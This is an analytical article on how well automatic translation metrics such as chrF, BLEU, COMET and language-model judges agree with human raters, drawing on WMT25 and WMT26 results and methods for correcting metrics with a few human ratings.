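A few bad outputs can dominate the average of a metric with no upper limit, such as TER. The reasoning version of Qwen3-8B, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, has a TER of 1,551, while the chat version has 99. Yet their chrF++ scores are only 1.25 points apart, at 33.66 and 34.91. A small number of outputs with long stray passages could produce this pattern, because every surplus word adds an edit to TER, while the chrF++ score of a single text cannot fall below 0.

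### What the result means for chrF++

If a software fault produced the impossible scores, they are evidence of a problem in the code, not in chrF++. The fault would also cast doubt on any other chrF++ results from the same code, including the results that led Wang and colleagues to list chrF++ among the metrics that rank systems consistently.

If the plot shows percentages, the values above 100 are legitimate, but chrF++ could still mislead a developer who used it to choose a temperature. Its score rose with temperature while COMET and COMETKiwi fell, so the developer might choose a temperature that makes the translations worse. This would be a stronger criticism than an out-of-range score, because the misleading result would come from a correct calculation.

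The seriousness of the problem depends on the size of the rise. A plotted value of 101 would be a gain of only 0.35 chrF++ points over greedy decoding, while 110 would be a gain of 3.5. The metrics that disagree are also all automatic, so human raters would have to confirm that Qwen3's translations got worse. A metric that is misleading about the effect of temperature may still rank different systems reasonably well at the same temperature.

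The quickest check is to find the greedy score on the plot's vertical axis. If chrF++ starts at 34.91, the plot shows ordinary scores and the values above 100 come from an error, but if it starts at 100, the values are percentages of the greedy score. Wang and colleagues say they have released their code, data and results, so other researchers could also rescore Qwen3's candidates with sacreBLEU and divide each average by 34.91. They could record the length, precision and recall at each temperature to see whether longer outputs caused the rise, and repeat the calculation with a β of 1 to see whether the rise depends on the extra weight for recall.

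## Which metrics agree with human judges on several translations of one source

If chrF++ is valid for sampled translation, it should rank translations of the same source roughly as people do. A direct test would need human ratings of many candidates from one system, which Wang and colleagues considered impractical to collect. The closest substitute is data from WMT, where people rate translations of the same source by about 20 systems.

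Many segment-level correlations are a weaker test than comparing translations of the same source, because a metric can do well on them just by giving lower scores to translations of hard sources. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues found in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) that metrics were insensitive to small differences between translations of one source, especially when all the translations were good and close in quality. Candidates from a strong system usually are.

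### Two measures of agreement

For single segments, WMT uses *pairwise accuracy* grouped by source. The evaluator takes every pair of translations of one source and checks whether the metric and the raters put them in the same order. Twenty translations make 190 pairs. If $C$ of the $N$ pairs have the same order under both, and $T$ pairs are tied under both, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C + T}{N}$$

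The evaluator averages this figure over the sources. In the running example, if raters prefer Output B to Output A, chrF gets that pair wrong.

Raters often give two translations the same score, but two chrF scores are rarely identical. *Tie calibration*, which Deutsch, Foster and Freitag proposed in 2023, treats two metric scores as tied if the gap between them is within a threshold. Suppose raters give three translations 90, 90 and 60, and chrF gives them 62, 60 and 45. Without a threshold, chrF ranks two of the three pairs correctly but misses the tie between the first two translations. With a threshold of 2 points, it gets all three pairs right. The evaluator uses the threshold that gives the metric its highest accuracy. Calibration only adds ties, so it cannot improve the accuracy of an automatic judge that gives every translation 90.

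For whole systems, WMT now uses *soft pairwise accuracy*. Ordinary pairwise accuracy checks only whether the metric and the raters pick the same winner, even if the two systems are practically equal. The soft version compares how sure each of them is. For systems $i$ and $j$, a significance test on the human ratings gives a p-value $p^H_{ij}$, and the same test on the metric's scores gives $p^A_{ij}$. With $n$ systems,

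$$\text{SPA} = \binom{n}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \left|p^H_{ij} - p^A_{ij}\right|\right)$$

If the p-values are 0.45 and 0.55, the metric and the raters favour different systems, but both results are very uncertain. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a miss, while the soft version gives 0.90. If the raters' p-value is 0.02 and the metric's is 0.98, the pair scores only 0.04. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, object that p-values measure neither the size of a difference nor the probability that it is real, and they regard the measure as a rule of thumb.

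### The WMT25 results

The 2025 evaluation covered 16 language pairs, with output from around 20 systems for each. The sources were news, short stories, social media posts and speech transcripts, kept in long, paragraph-like segments. The organisers picked hard sources with a program that estimates difficulty. For 14 pairs, raters marked minor and major errors and then gave each translation a score from 0 to 100. For the other two, they also sorted the errors into categories, and a formula turned the errors into a score. The organisers collected ratings only for the half of the inputs that the systems had translated most differently, to avoid rating near-identical translations.

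Lavie and colleagues tested 48 metrics and judges on this material. Twelve of the judges were general language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, given a standard prompt asking for a score. The table gives averages for the 14 language pairs with references. YiSi-1 measures embedding similarity and gives more weight to rarer words. TASER-Ref uses OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers. The metrics in the last two rows are deliberately denied information they should need. The organisers included them to show how well a metric can do without it.

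| | Systems (SPA) | Segments (pairwise accuracy) | Segment rank cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 | 1 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 2 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 3 |
| TASER-Ref | 0.846 | 0.549 | 5 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 | 6 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 8 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 | 18 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 | 20 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 | 31 |
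| Sees only the output | 0.572 | 0.494 | 17 |
| Sees only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 | 37 |

A rank cluster groups metrics whose scores do not differ significantly, although the method can put two such metrics in different clusters. YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore filled the top three clusters for single segments, above every trained metric. Language-model judges ranked highest for whole systems. Both results differ from WMT22, where trained metrics were far ahead of chrF and BLEU.

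The metric in the last row uses only the source, so it gives all translations of that source the same score and is right only when the raters' scores are tied too. Its segment accuracy of 0.193 therefore implies that about 19% of the pairs were ties. A metric that ordered every pair at random would get half of the rest right, for an accuracy of about 0.40. chrF's 0.554 is well above that, but it means chrF matched the raters' order on at most about 69% of the pairs they scored differently. The same calculation gives 67% for COMET-22 and 66% for MetricX-25. A developer using any of these metrics to choose between two translations would often pick the worse one.

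On single segments, BLEU scored 1.1 percentage points below chrF and 0.4 above COMET-22. For whole systems, its lead over COMET-22 was much larger, at 0.770 to 0.709. The organisers ran chrF without word n-grams, so the comparison did not include chrF++. Popović found only a small difference between chrF and chrF++, so chrF++ would probably have had a similar result.

COMETKiwi's result is more worrying for anyone who uses it to choose among samples, because on single segments it scored slightly below a metric that uses neither the source nor a reference. Such a metric can detect awkward writing, but it cannot detect that "Sunday" should be "Monday".

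### Why language-model judges did badly on single segments

GPT-4.1 was the best at comparing systems but only moderately good at comparing translations of one source. Claude 4 was also near the top at comparing systems, but it scored 0.352 at comparing translations of one source, below the 0.40 expected from random ordering.

Tied scores are the likely reason. Language models tend to give round scores, such as 85 or 90, so several translations of one source can easily get the same score. Each tie counts as an error if the human raters saw a difference. A judge that usually ordered translations correctly could score below 0.40 only if it gave many ties. Ties do less harm over a whole test set, because a better system gets more 90s and fewer 85s, which raises its average.

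Ties would be an even bigger problem with ten candidates from one system. If a judge scores all ten at 90, the scores can't be used to choose between them, though their average may still be a good measure of the system.

### Possible causes of the upset

Lavie and colleagues call the segment-level result surprising and say it needs further analysis. They suggest that harder sources, fewer and longer segments, and a wider range of languages and translation quality may have contributed.

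Segment length is a plausible cause. A paragraph contains many more n-grams than a sentence, so one synonym that doesn't match the reference affects the score less. Years earlier, Dreyer and Marcu similarly found that BLEU did far better on documents than on sentences. Trained metrics, however, had learned largely from shorter texts. The organisers did not test this explanation by splitting the paragraphs and scoring them again.

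They did rule out the choice of system-level measure as the explanation. Soft pairwise accuracy uses averages of segment scores, which is not how chrF and BLEU normally score a test set. With ordinary pairwise accuracy, which does not use those averages, chrF scored 0.783 and BLEU 0.767, almost the same as before.

A more successful explanation was that developers had tuned some of the translation systems to raise automatic scores, which biases those metrics in favour of these systems. The organisers repeated the comparison with systems that were unlikely to have been tuned this way, mostly general language models and public translation services.

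| Agreement on systems (SPA) | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned on metrics |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

Without the tuned systems, COMET-22 matched BLEU, and its deficit against chrF shrank by four fifths. Much of chrF's system-level advantage therefore came from how few developers now train systems to score well on it. If chrF became a popular training target, it would probably lose that advantage. The organisers ran this check only for whole systems. The segment-level gap between chrF and COMET-22 is just 0.015, so removing the tuned systems might close or reverse it.

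Output in the wrong language seems a less likely cause. COMET is known to handle it badly, but chrF was no better overall than COMET-22 at finding disastrous translations at WMT25, where some systems wrote Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic or mixed other languages into Bhojpuri. The organisers counted a translation as disastrous if a rater had scored it below 10 out of 100, and calculated an F-score for each metric at its best cut-off. For Serbian, chrF reached 17%, BLEU 18% and COMET-22 42%, while a second human rater reached 86%. For Bhojpuri, chrF did slightly better than COMET-22, by 36% to 30%. chrF's Serbian figure is oddly low, because Latin text shares almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference and should score close to zero.

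chrF and BLEU agreed much less with raters on systems when the references were weaker. In some language pairs, such as English–Icelandic, raters placed the human reference alone at the top. In others, such as English–Chinese, they ranked it around the middle. Agreement on systems was 0.152 lower for chrF in the second group than in the first, and 0.151 lower for BLEU, but only 0.043 lower for COMET-22. The groups also differ in language, so the references may not explain the whole drop. Still, the pattern counts against using chrF for systems that translate better than the reference translator.

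The organisers also calculated that at a score gap of 2.8 chrF points or 3.0 BLEU points, there was an 80% chance that human raters would find a significant difference in the same direction. The metrics' own significance tests usually require a much smaller gap, about 0.66 points for chrF and 0.87 for BLEU.

### How well the result applies to sampled candidates

The choice of which inputs to rate may have affected the result. For each input, the organisers used chrF to compare every system's output with every other's, and they kept the inputs whose outputs shared the least wording. On those inputs, chrF scores against the reference are likely to be spread out, which makes it easier for chrF to separate good translations from bad ones.

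But the selection could also have hurt chrF, since very different outputs leave more room for harmless rewording. YiSi-1 and BERTScore, which the organisers did not use to choose the inputs, did as well as chrF, so the selection is unlikely to explain the whole result. The larger problem for this comparison is that the selection left out the inputs whose translations were most alike. Ten samples from one system at a low temperature may resemble those translations more than the ones that raters saw.

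The translations also came from different systems, some much better than others. If a weak system regularly leaves out clauses, chrF can rank its translation below a strong system's without detecting fine differences in quality. Samples from one model share strengths and weaknesses, so these easy pairs are rarer. chrF's accuracy on such samples is probably lower than 0.554, and the metrics could rank in a different order.

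The human ratings are also open to doubt. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark the errors in 600 English–Russian translations from WMT24 and WMT25, two for each of 300 sources. Three linguists worked on each translation. Popov and colleagues used two of the three as the standard and measured how often other judges preferred the same translation in each pair.

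| Judge | Agreement with the experts on the better translation |
|---|---|
| Third expert | 75.3% |
| Untrained assessors, translations side by side | 68.0% |
| Untrained assessors, one translation at a time | 65.0% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 58.3% |
| WMT's own annotators | 42.7% |

WMT's annotators marked only about 12% of the errors that the experts found, while the third expert marked 47%. These missed errors probably explain why the annotators fell below 50%, because two translations with no marked errors are tied. The comparison ranks translations by their marked errors, but the WMT25 evaluation used the annotators' scores from 0 to 100, and those scores may be more informative. Even so, annotators who miss most errors are a poor standard for judging metrics on small differences.

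Random mistakes by raters would move every metric's agreement with them closer to chance without favouring any one metric. A habit the raters share, such as rewarding familiar wording, could change the metrics' ranking. This is a serious concern because chrF beat COMET-22 at WMT22 when crowd workers rated the translations but lost when professionals did. Popov and colleagues did not test chrF or BLEU, so their ratings don't show whether chrF's 2025 lead would hold under a stricter rating standard.

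The same study showed that language-model judges can do much better on single segments than they did at WMT25. Its judge prompts GPT-5.4 to mark individual errors and gives it examples that several linguists had agreed on. It picked the experts' choice in 67.0% of pairs. A version that combined the answers of three models reached 69.3%, ahead of xCOMET-XXL and slightly ahead of the untrained assessors. Marking errors produces finer distinctions than asking for one round score, so it would reduce ties.

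### Whether the 2025 result has held

*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) lists chrF's good results among the "anomalies" of recent evaluations. For this paper, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues had ten professional translators re-rate WMT25's English–Korean translations, in 23 documents, and published the average scores of nine machine systems. The table shows how many of the 36 pairs of systems each metric ranks in the same order as the translators, using the averages for complete documents. GEMBA V2 is a language-model judge.

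| Metric | Pairs in the translators' order |
|---|---|
| GEMBA V2 | 32 of 36 |
| chrF | 30 of 36 |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 28 of 36 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 27 of 36 |
| COMETKiwi-XXL | 22 of 36 |

As at WMT25, a language-model judge came first and chrF ranked ahead of the trained metrics. The gaps are small, the translators could not reliably separate several of the systems, and the result covers only one language pair. But seeing the same pattern with new, professional ratings makes it less likely that chrF's system-level result at WMT25 was due to the particular annotators used there.

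Kim and colleagues also found that the standard WMT rating method can miss inconsistencies across a document. They mixed segments from different systems into one document, so that names and levels of politeness could change from one paragraph to the next. When asked directly, readers identified the consistent version in 87.3% of trials. Yet translators using the WMT method gave the mixed documents almost the same scores as the consistent ones. Every metric agreed better with the human ranking on the mixed documents, and chrF gained the most. Part of chrF's apparent success may therefore come from a rating method that misses problems across a document, which chrF cannot detect either.

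*LocQE* (2026) provides some support from outside WMT. It compares metrics with human ratings of English–German localisation (adapting products and their texts for another market), using 317 source segments. Overlap metrics correlated with the ratings substantially better than in earlier work, while the trained metrics all had similar correlations. The sample included human translations, which raters preferred to machine output 61% of the time, so many of the comparisons may have been easier than choosing between two outputs from one model.

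The next full test was WMT26, held in Budapest on 28 and 29 October 2026. The organisers' findings are subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. The subtitle suggests that small language models that anyone can download did well at evaluating translations. It does not show whether chrF still outperforms the trained metrics on single segments, the result that matters most for comparing candidates.

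According to the WMT26 task description (2026), the task would cover 21 language pairs, many of them new, and its references would be either corrected machine translations or automatically generated. chrF and BLEU could then favour systems whose translations resemble those of the system used to produce the references.

The organisers also changed the human rating method. Garland and Berger (2026), who entered a judge based on GPT-5.4, point out in *Pterodactyl* that nobody could know in advance how this would affect the results. A new task asked entrants to find translations with no errors, so they had to choose a cut-off score. Garland and Berger looked for a prompt whose accuracy on older data stayed nearly the same when they moved the cut-off, even if another prompt had a higher peak. Agrawal and colleagues had argued for this kind of task in 2024, and reported that metrics often overrated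 or underrated translations in which people found no errors.

### Judging translations side by side

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes the new method at WMT26, which shows raters several translations of one source together. Raters mark the errors in each translation and score it from 0 to 100 in steps of five. They have to read the source only once, and an error that is obvious in one translation can alert them to the same error in another.

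Zouhar and colleagues tried the method on 97 English–Japanese segments from WMT25, with nine machine systems and a human translation. When professional translators saw one translation at a time, two translators' scores for the same translation differed by 20.0 points on average. Showing three at once reduced the difference to 17.0 points and the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds. Showing four was slower and less consistent than showing three. Raters also scored a translation very slightly lower when a much better one was beside it.

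A difference of 17 points between two professionals is still large. If two candidates are really five points apart, one rating of each will often put them in the wrong order. A test of metrics on samples from one system would therefore need several raters for each candidate or a large number of sources.

Automatic judges may benefit from side-by-side comparison too. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that samples several candidates and chooses one by a round-robin vote among them. Its choices correlated with human judgements much better than those of more standard methods based on quality scores. This is closer to the situation of a developer with ten candidates than any of the WMT rankings are. It also avoids tied scores, because each vote is a choice between translations.

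### Correcting a metric with a few human ratings

A developer who wants to compare two systems, or one model at two temperatures, does not have to trust a metric completely. Gao and colleagues propose having people rate the outputs for some of the sources and using those ratings to correct the metric's verdict on the rest. Let $\bar{m}$ be the average difference between the two systems' metric scores, and $\bar{h}$ the average difference between their human ratings. The estimate of the true difference is

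$$\hat{\delta} = \lambda\,\bar{m}_{\text{unrated}} + \left(\bar{h}_{\text{rated}} - \lambda\,\bar{m}_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the metric gets. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the metric puts system X ahead by 4 points on 800 unrated sources. On 80 rated sources, the metric puts X ahead by 3.5 points but people put it ahead by only 1. The metric has overrated X by 2.5 points there, so the corrected estimate is 1.5.

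The correction removes the average gain or loss in metric score that a system gets from its habitual wording, which a larger test set cannot do. It works even with a bad metric if the rated sources are chosen at random, but a bad metric saves fewer human ratings. When there are many more unrated sources than rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is about $r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the human and metric score differences on the same sources. A correlation of 0.3 saves about 9% of the ratings, and a correlation of 0.6 saves about 36%.

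Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of WMT data from 2022 to 2024, with 20 to 200 rated sources. The 95% confidence intervals from a language-model judge alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone. On Czech–Ukrainian, both BLEU and MetricX narrowed the intervals, MetricX by considerably more. These data predate the surprising WMT25 results, so MetricX's advantage over BLEU may be smaller on newer material.

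The method corrects average scores, so it can show whether a higher temperature makes a model's translations worse overall. It cannot correct the score of an individual translation, so a developer who uses chrF to pick the best of ten will still sometimes pick a wrong one, such as the one with "Sunday".
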